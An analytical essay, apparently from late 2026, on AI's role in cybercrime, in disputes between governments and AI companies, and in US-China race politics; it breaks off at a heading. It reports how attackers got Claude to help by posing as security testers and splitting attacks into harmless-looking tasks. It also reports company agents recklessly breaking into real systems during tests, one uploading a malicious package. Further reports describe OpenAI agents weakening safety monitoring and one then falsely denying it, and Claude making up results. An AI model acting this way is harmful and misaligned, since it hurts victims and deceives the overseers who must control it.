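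The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and getting in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. People also decided what to steal. Claude sometimes exaggerated or made things up, such as passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

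Outsiders raised several doubts.

- The report contained no technical traces, such as internet addresses or malware samples, that other investigators could look for in their own networks. It also gave no evidence for blaming the Chinese state.
- Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.
- The security researcher Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get so much more cooperation from the models than ordinary users do.
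- IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from a think tank that studies AI policy, took the development seriously but noted that nobody knew what the operation had achieved.

The figure of 80 to 90 percent also depends on what counts as work. Hackers have used automatic scanners for decades, and if every automated step counts, a scanner that checks 10,000 addresses unattended has done nearly all the work. People kept only a few decisions for themselves, but those decisions were important.

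Microsoft, Google and several governments have now described attacks from 2026 similar to the one Anthropic reported earlier, which makes Anthropic's account of the method much more credible. The 2026 attacks don't help establish that the Chinese state was behind the earlier one. Anthropic's 2026 report includes technical traces for several groups, so other investigators can check more of it than of its earlier account.

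### An extortionist with an AI assistant

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that August, describes the clearest early criminal case. One hacker used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month and threaten to publish it. The victims included hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The hacker demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency, according to The Japan Times (2025). Claude analysed stolen financial records to help set the sums, and drafted the ransom notes.

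Extortion gangs used to split this work among people who broke in, people who sorted the data and people who negotiated. Police have often caught gangs through quarrels and informers, and a criminal working alone is less exposed to both.

By 2026 larger groups were working this way too. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic reported that in another theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

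### How much has AI changed crime?

The FBI's complaint centre counted AI-related crime separately for the first time in its report on 2025. *FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report* lists 22,364 such complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million. The Record's *FBI: Cyber fraud surges to $17.6 billion* puts total complaints at 1,008,597 and losses from internet-enabled fraud at $17.6 billion, or 85 percent of all losses. AI-related crime therefore made up about 2 percent of complaints and 4 percent of losses.

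The true share is probably higher, because a victim fooled by a cloned voice or a well-written email may never learn that AI produced it. The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average. Criminals may use AI more in investment fraud, where losses are large anyway, so the difference doesn't show that AI makes fraud twice as profitable.

These figures cover fraud before the agent attacks of autumn 2026, and nobody has published comparable figures for hacking since then. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, says it has responded to "numerous" incidents involving the new frameworks but gives no number. Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026) lists AI, encryption and proxies among the factors expanding cybercrime.

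On 3 November, experts at Britain's NCSC had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the agency's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both findings can be true if hackers were switching to AI faster than the total number of attacks was growing. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported the agency as saying that the attacks exploited old weaknesses, such as missing passwords and badly configured systems, and that the AI tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

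Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers only partly conflicts with this view, because AI gives attackers time to try many more targets without needing new skills. Google's figures suggest that more is changing than the amount of labour available to attackers. It counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers had exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. However, one month is a short record, and defenders using AI may also be noticing more of these attacks.

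### What company reports leave out

An AI company can report only the misuse it detects on its own service. In 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how the attackers used Claude, and in its 2026 report it cautioned that the published cases "aren't typical misuse". No AI company can detect the misuse of an open-weight model on a private computer. The NCSC attributes much of the fall in attackers' costs to cheap open models and the illegal resale of access to closed ones.

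Hackers also steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use an AI model. To the AI company, the hacker's activity then looks like the customer's, and the customer pays for it. The French-speaking activist worked this way for a month.

Trends in these reports are therefore hard to interpret. If a company describes ten cases one year and twenty the next, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have become better at finding it. AI companies also have a commercial interest in looking vigilant, and security firms such as CrowdStrike sell protection against the attacks they describe. Reports from national agencies are a partial check, but the agencies rely heavily on the same firms for information.

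### How attribution works

To identify attackers, investigators first compare their servers, code and habits with those from earlier attacks, and ask who would want what was stolen. Police can get records from hosting companies and follow ransom payments. Intelligence agencies may have better evidence from spying on the attackers, but are reluctant to publish it. A government then has to decide whether naming a culprit is worth the harm to diplomatic relations.

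| Attack | Time until the United States publicly named a culprit | Named culprit |
|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | 3 days | DarkSide, a criminal gang |
| Sony Pictures, November 2014 | 25 days | North Korea |
| Viasat satellite network, February 2022 | 11 weeks | Russia |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | 7 months | North Korea |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Nearly 8 months | Russia |

These are announcement dates, and officials often knew or strongly suspected who was responsible before then. The gang in the Colonial case was identified quickly because extortionists, unlike spies, have to tell their victims whom to pay.

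AI agents weaken several kinds of evidence about who carried out an attack. Code that investigators recognise from an earlier attack is a valuable clue, but an agent can rewrite malware in minutes, and many unrelated groups now use the same frameworks. An attacker's skill has also become a weaker clue, since Anthropic's analysis of misuse found that hackers no longer need to be experts to handle every stage of a break-in. Google believes its attackers spoke Russian because of comments in their code, but a hacker anywhere could have a language model write such comments.

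Other evidence has improved. Agents tend to leave many traces, and the FBI notes that ARTEX sometimes leaves its own name in the victim's records. A hacker who uses a company's model also gives that company a detailed record of the operation, including mistakes and half-finished plans. Anthropic could tell from such a record that two of the Changsha hackers were students. Attribution may therefore become easier when attackers use hosted models and harder when they run open-weight models, which careful attackers, including the best state agencies, have good reason to choose.

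Even quick attribution is slow compared with an attack. In December 2026 Microsoft described a break-in at an internet provider where attackers using another of the frameworks took over three servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026).

### How a crime could become a conflict between states

Almost all cybercrime stays a matter for the police. But even a small risk that an attack causes a crisis between states adds up if AI multiplies the attacks. If one serious attack in 10,000 caused a dangerous crisis, 1,000 serious attacks a year would cause about one crisis a decade, and 10,000 would cause about one a year. These odds are invented, but there are real precedents for three ways an attack could cause such a crisis.

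A government might mistake criminals for a foreign state. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, somebody broke into American military computers. Some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. The hackers turned out to be two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old Israeli who had coached them. Investigators reached the teenagers in about three weeks, before anyone had retaliated. The break-ins had done little damage, so waiting carried little risk. It would be riskier to wait if AI agents were shutting down power stations. Accidents could also cause confusion. In the autumn of 2026 outages hit Microsoft's services and several American agencies, including the National Security Agency, and officials blamed most of them on technical faults.

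A state can also shelter or hire the criminals, as rulers once did with privateers. In May 2021 the attack on Colonial Pipeline cut off the American east coast's main fuel supply for five days. President Biden said that the gang was in Russia but that the Russian government did not appear to be involved, which left Russia room to cooperate. Biden raised the matter with Vladimir Putin in Geneva that June, and in January 2022 Russia arrested members of another gang, REvil. A senior American official said that one of them had carried out the Colonial attack. The cooperation collapsed when Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The dispute over the pipeline did not escalate because the fuel returned quickly and the two governments were still willing to talk, conditions that may not hold after another attack.

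Finally, the damage might be so great that a government feels it must respond, whoever is to blame. In April 2022 the Russian-speaking gang Conti crippled Costa Rica's finance ministry and then other public bodies. The new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency and said the country was "at war". Costa Rica had no army and no enemy state to strike, so it sought technical help from abroad. The United States offered a reward of up to $10 million for information on Conti's leaders.

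A military power could respond with force, but even very expensive attacks have not yet led one to do so. NotPetya looked like criminal ransomware and did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. The United States and its allies blamed Russian military intelligence and responded with sanctions and criminal charges. By the time they assigned blame, eight months had passed. The losses were spread over many companies and countries, and no deaths were clearly due to the attack. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its promise of collective defence, but it has not said how severe the attack would have to be. A criminal who released an AI agent into a hospital network or a power grid could not know how much damage would trigger that promise.

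## Conflicts between governments and AI companies

In 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google also broke into outside computers, though nobody at the companies intended this. A foreign government that found such an agent in its network would find it hard to tell whether the company was working for the US government, because that same year the US government fought Anthropic in court but also reportedly persuaded three AI companies to stop a line of research.

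### Break-ins by the companies' own agents

In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning tougher rules for AI. Agents also got into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models.

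Other break-ins began as security tests. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models meant to attack a simulation attacked real systems instead, because a setup error had left the test connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide what they did. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

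The recklessness is harder to fix than the setup error. A person hired to test a network's security would normally stop if they found a stranger's data in it.

By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies. Since August it has been able to fine such companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, which would mean it doesn't cover these tests.

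### How a rival state might read a break-in

If the portal had belonged to China's health ministry, Chinese investigators would have found a skilled intruder working from the servers of an American company that sells AI to the Pentagon. They might have heard nothing from the company for three months. A spy agency caught breaking in might also claim that a test had gone wrong. American officials could truthfully deny involvement but couldn't explain the intrusion, because the company hadn't told them about it either.

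A break-in at a health portal would be unlikely to start a war, since states tolerate a lot of spying. But if an AI agent accidentally got into a power grid or a missile-warning network during a crisis over Taiwan, the intrusion could look like preparation for an attack. Rendall and colleagues think miscalculation is especially likely when leaders must decide quickly while handling huge streams of AI-generated data.

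The company would have unusually good evidence of its innocence, because it could record the agent's instructions and every step the agent took. But giving the record to a rival government would expose trade secrets, and the rival might not believe it. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and that one had then falsely denied it.

Chinese officials would also consider how closely the company works with the American armed forces. The evidence of this can be confusing, as Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon show.

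### The two limits Anthropic kept

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for them, and by January 2026 allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it can't see what the military asks Claude to do, and can't alter a model or shut it down once the military has it.

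In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Anthropic's AI model Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

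The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and their commanders decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, cited two concerns. He said Anthropic had proposed at a December 2025 meeting that the military call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic replied that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

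Michael's first example is the more persuasive, because people defending a base against a swarm of drones can't wait for a company to answer the phone. But this is a reason to choose another supplier, which Amodei had offered to make easier. The Pentagon went much further than changing suppliers.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If the company refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

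Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred anyone who did business with the armed forces from doing any business with Anthropic. On 28 February the United States went to war with Iran, reportedly still using Claude.

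### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth's department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | California district court, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive |
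| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Much of the conflict comes from the wording of the two laws. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts do disagree about the government's motive, which matters because the Constitution forbids officials to punish a company for its opinions.

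Judge Lin of the California court pointed out that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here". By April the government was discussing how to use Claude Mythos Preview, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly begun to deploy it. Lin thought nobody would behave this way towards a company they seriously suspected of sabotage. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but not to impose such sweeping penalties.

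The appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic had no off switch for Claude. But Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. Judge Katsas wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

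Both remarks apply to any company's model, and in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. Any supplier could train its next model to refuse an order. Anthropic differs in having said openly what it would not allow, and its critics think the Pentagon should worry for that reason. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, feared that other suppliers would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. They might then keep their doubts to themselves, which would not make their models any safer to rely on.

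On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but Lin found that it had no authority to stop its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

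### The reported pause in cryptography research

Anthropic was privately sharing information with the NSA while it was suing another part of the government. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the agency that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

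On 3 December 2026 The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. According to a Reuters report carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the NSA had also asked Google. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on problems that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

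The same two sources said that the NSA was considering three further restrictions:

- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would see any important discovery first.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be binding or who would enforce them. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports, saying it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

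In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to their internal and commercial models. But they also said that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and they did not mention a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating on a podcast the next day. He called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

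The security expert Christopher Soghoian thinks the NSA's plan will fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans can't. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. This comparison overstates the loss because the pause covers one field and the 90 days refer to AI in general. Requiring clearances could do more lasting damage because American AI companies employ many foreign experts, who would need exemptions or have to leave the work to others.

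The NSA has a better case for delaying publication than for stopping research. Keeping a discovery secret gives banks and ministries time to replace their codes, unless China finds the same weakness or steals the result. If the research stops, nobody in the United States learns which codes to replace first.

### Competition and promises to pause

In February 2026, the same month as the Pentagon's ultimatum, Anthropic weakened its safety policy. Since 2023, the company had promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, whatever its competitors did. The new version dropped that unilateral commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept racing ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

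Whether this is right depends on how competitors would respond. Suppose a careful company has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster and each of its four rivals has a 3 percent chance. The combined risk is about 12.4 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the response matters:

| If the careful company stops and its rivals | Each rival's risk | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|
| carry on as before | 3% | 11.5% |
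| hurry to take its customers | 3.5% | 13.3% |
| take the warning seriously and slow down | 2% | 7.8% |

Anthropic in effect bets against the last row. It may be right, but it would lose billions by stopping, which gives it a strong reason to believe that stopping is useless.

Anthropic kept a narrower promise, to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. The first condition can be hard to judge. In November 2026 Epoch AI found the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly level. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, warned in TIME that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that causes alarm.

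On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". They accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They included people who want AI to develop faster as well as people who fear it, so not all of them wanted Anthropic to pause, though they all distrusted it.

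Competition also weakened Anthropic's position against the Pentagon, because one company's refusal mostly changes who supplies the armed forces. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but their employers' models were still for sale.

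In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, Goldstein argues that the leading companies should agree on common safety rules themselves, because Washington may take years to act. Companies that joined would no longer fear falling behind one another, but each would have to trust the others to keep the rules. A request from a government agency may also get rivals to act together. According to Reuters' sources, the cryptography pause happened because one agency asked three rivals to stop the same research, and all three did so within a few weeks of one another. But such a request, like an American law, does not reach Chinese companies.

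### Independent parties or instruments of the state?

Goldstein describes AI companies as "architects and instruments" of global security, whose influence rivals that of states. The events of 2026 support the first claim better than the second. Anthropic decided what Claude could do and which military uses to refuse, and it found weaknesses in cryptography that worried the NSA. But when the government objected, it could cancel Anthropic's contracts and warn off its customers, while Anthropic, which had none of the East India Company's means of resisting, could only sue.

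American AI companies act independently when they decide what to build and sell, but as instruments of the state when the armed forces use their models. Chinese companies are less free to refuse, because a 2017 law requires them to assist state intelligence work. The break-ins come closest to a conflict set off by AI, since the government did not order them and nobody at the companies wanted them.

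Under international law, a state is generally responsible for a private company's actions only if it directed or controlled them, or adopted them afterwards. A state must also not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. The United States could therefore argue that it was not responsible for a stray OpenAI agent, provided it had not known about the agent and acted once it found out.

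Closer supervision makes this defence less convincing. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or held back several of them, in what resembles "a secret regulatory regime". Such checks could prevent accidents, but if an agent running on a model the NSA had examined still escaped, a Chinese official who knew this would struggle to believe that the agency had played no part. Supervising the companies openly would help, because the United States could then show what its inspectors had and had not checked.

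## What governments say and do about a race

American officials often say that the United States is racing China to build the most powerful AI. In public, Chinese leaders talk mostly about development, safety and cooperation. What the two governments believe matters if fear can help lead a leader to attack. Their statements are an imperfect guide to those beliefs, because leaders speak to persuade and have reasons to hide both fear and ambition.

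### American statements and actions

In 2024 a congressional commission called for a new Manhattan Project, a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall and colleagues quote it. Under its plan, Congress would fund private AI and data centre companies through long contracts rather than set up a secret government laboratory, and the Pentagon would give the companies' orders its highest priority for supplies. In November 2025 the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission, which it compared to the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is to use AI in scientific research rather than to build AGI.

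"Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", published by the US government in July 2025, predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. It compares the contest to the space race. On that view, the United States wins by getting most of the world to use American chips and models. China would have less reason to attack a rival that was winning customers than one that was about to gain a decisive advantage.

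President Trump was blunter in 2026, when he proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States led China and would go on leading. It is unclear from the slogan what the winner gets, and his policy has been less single-minded than his language. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, which is odd if it believes it is in a race for supremacy.

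### Xi Jinping's public position

Chinese President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that AI must be "always under human control" and should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He urged governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which sounds like a complaint about American export controls.

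Xi also offered poorer countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years, and said China would help 30 countries use an AI weather-warning system. He announced that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, had been established in Shanghai. China, like the United States in its Action Plan, wants other countries to adopt its technology and rules.

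The speech is only weak evidence that China isn't seeking a decisive advantage, because a government seeking one would be unlikely to announce it at a conference.

Chinese companies are more open about their ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to come and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Alibaba does not speak for the Chinese state, but Chinese officials are almost certainly aware of the idea.

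### How analysts read Chinese policy

Jacob Stokes's August 2026 report for CNAS examined Chinese policy using four interpretations of whether and how far the country is pursuing AGI. He concluded that China's approach was probably best described as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the guiding goal for Chinese AI developers that it is for Silicon Valley, and it might never be.

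The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research organisation, argues that AGI is already part of China's plans for modernisation. It traces the goal from a Politburo session in 2018, through local programmes that began in 2020, to the national "AI+" plan of August 2025. In its account, Chinese leaders want both breakthroughs and the spread of AI through the economy, and think each helps the other.

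The wording of such plans can be mild enough that a government could follow it without spending much on AGI. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian quotes a policy text that calls on people to "explore pathways" towards AGI, in a sentence that also promotes AI agents, robots and swarm intelligence.

According to American Affairs, some Chinese researchers doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI and expect to reach it instead through "embodied AI", meaning machines such as robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* (2025) documents state support for this approach, which also has commercial uses. If it worked, American analysts watching for a giant training run might miss the breakthrough.

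Another view, that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, may be the most influential in China, according to American Affairs. Electricity made countries richer as factories and homes adopted it, and being first to generate it mattered much less. A leader who thinks of AI this way has little reason to risk a war over who builds AGI first.

Chinese companies' lower spending on AI fits the electricity view, but it is ambiguous evidence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. In February 2025 Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year, though it later said it would spend more. Chinese companies may be spending less because they expect less from AGI, or because export controls stop them from buying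 the chips they want.

At a CNAS event in spring 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why America's lead in AI had not already done more damage to relations with China. He said that if he were Xi and believed what the AI companies were saying, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". Rinehart (2025) noted in *China’s AI Strategy* that the panel largely left the question unanswered.

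There are at least three possible answers. Chinese leaders may not believe the companies. They may believe them but expect to catch up within months, as AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* suggests when it calls China an "aggressive fast follower". Or they may be alarmed and hiding it while they prepare. Only an alarmed government would be likely to consider a preventive attack, but outsiders might struggle to tell it from a relaxed one.

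Beliefs can also change. Qian quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who was relieved in December 2025 that China did not seem "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is close and enormously important. He feared that a late change of mind would be dangerous, because the later a country starts, the more it has to pay to catch up.

### Who promotes the idea of a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in a 2026 book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that the story of China racing to reach superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). China could compete hard over chips, robots and chatbots without joining such a race.

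Some of the people who describe AI development as a race gain from doing so. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American companies could not use copyrighted works. The legal protection it was asking for was worth a great deal to the company. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in confrontation exaggerated a foreign threat.

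Commercial interest explains only part of it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a WIRED report that traces the October 2022 export controls to several officials and policy researchers, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. The controls came a month before ChatGPT, when few politicians were thinking about AGI. The people behind them were certainly "US-associated", but worry about dangerous technology is not a commercial motive.

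Critics can also object that a story's origin doesn't show whether it is true, since a company that profits from a warning may still be right. The Jamestown Foundation's evidence about state plans comes from Chinese documents, and DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI.

This evidence shows interest in AGI, but the story also claims that China's leaders expect the first country to reach superintelligence to dominate the rest, and that they are organising the country around getting there first. Rendall and colleagues see no sign of this in China's public behaviour, and they note that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) contrasts China with US companies in its title. The public evidence therefore supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's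 view, but nobody outside China's leadership can rule out a secret effort.

A false story could still start a real race. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, sets out an argument he often hears from people who work on AI safety:

1. America must slow down before it builds an AI that escapes human control.
2. America can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
4. Therefore America can't slow down.

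A Chinese official could make the same argument with the countries swapped, and each government would then be racing because of a guess about the other. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition is real but questions the belief that the first country across a finish line gains a permanent advantage. Without that belief, governments would see much less to lose by slowing down.

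### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI despite their rivalry. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi discussed AI and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

Xi and Trump met again at the White House on 24 September. According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), they launched a dialogue on AI but left Taiwan and technology competition unresolved. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the dialogue would cover risks and benefits and that its next meeting would take place by November. The leaders also agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and, according to ABC News' *China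 and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The official name is the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The name therefore doesn't show that either government expects AI far beyond human ability, and searching official documents for "super intelligence" will now return many results that are only about AI in general.

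Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release. It also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

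Some people have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. It could help with accidents like the break-ins by AI companies' own agents, since a quick warning from the US government would look better than Chinese investigators discovering the break-in themselves. But the US government could only give that warning if the companies told it first. In the Australian case, three months passed before the affected government heard anything.

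An alert channel between governments also depends on the receiving side answering. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert.

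Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), announced plans for an action plan on "strategic stability" between the two countries, but neither this phrase nor "minimum guardrails" commits anyone to a particular limit.

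On the same day, Trump said he opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought new American chip restrictions would test the improvement in relations.

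The talks could still make an accidental war less likely, but they do little to stop a government from starting a war because it fears losing the race, since neither side has offered to limit what it builds.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

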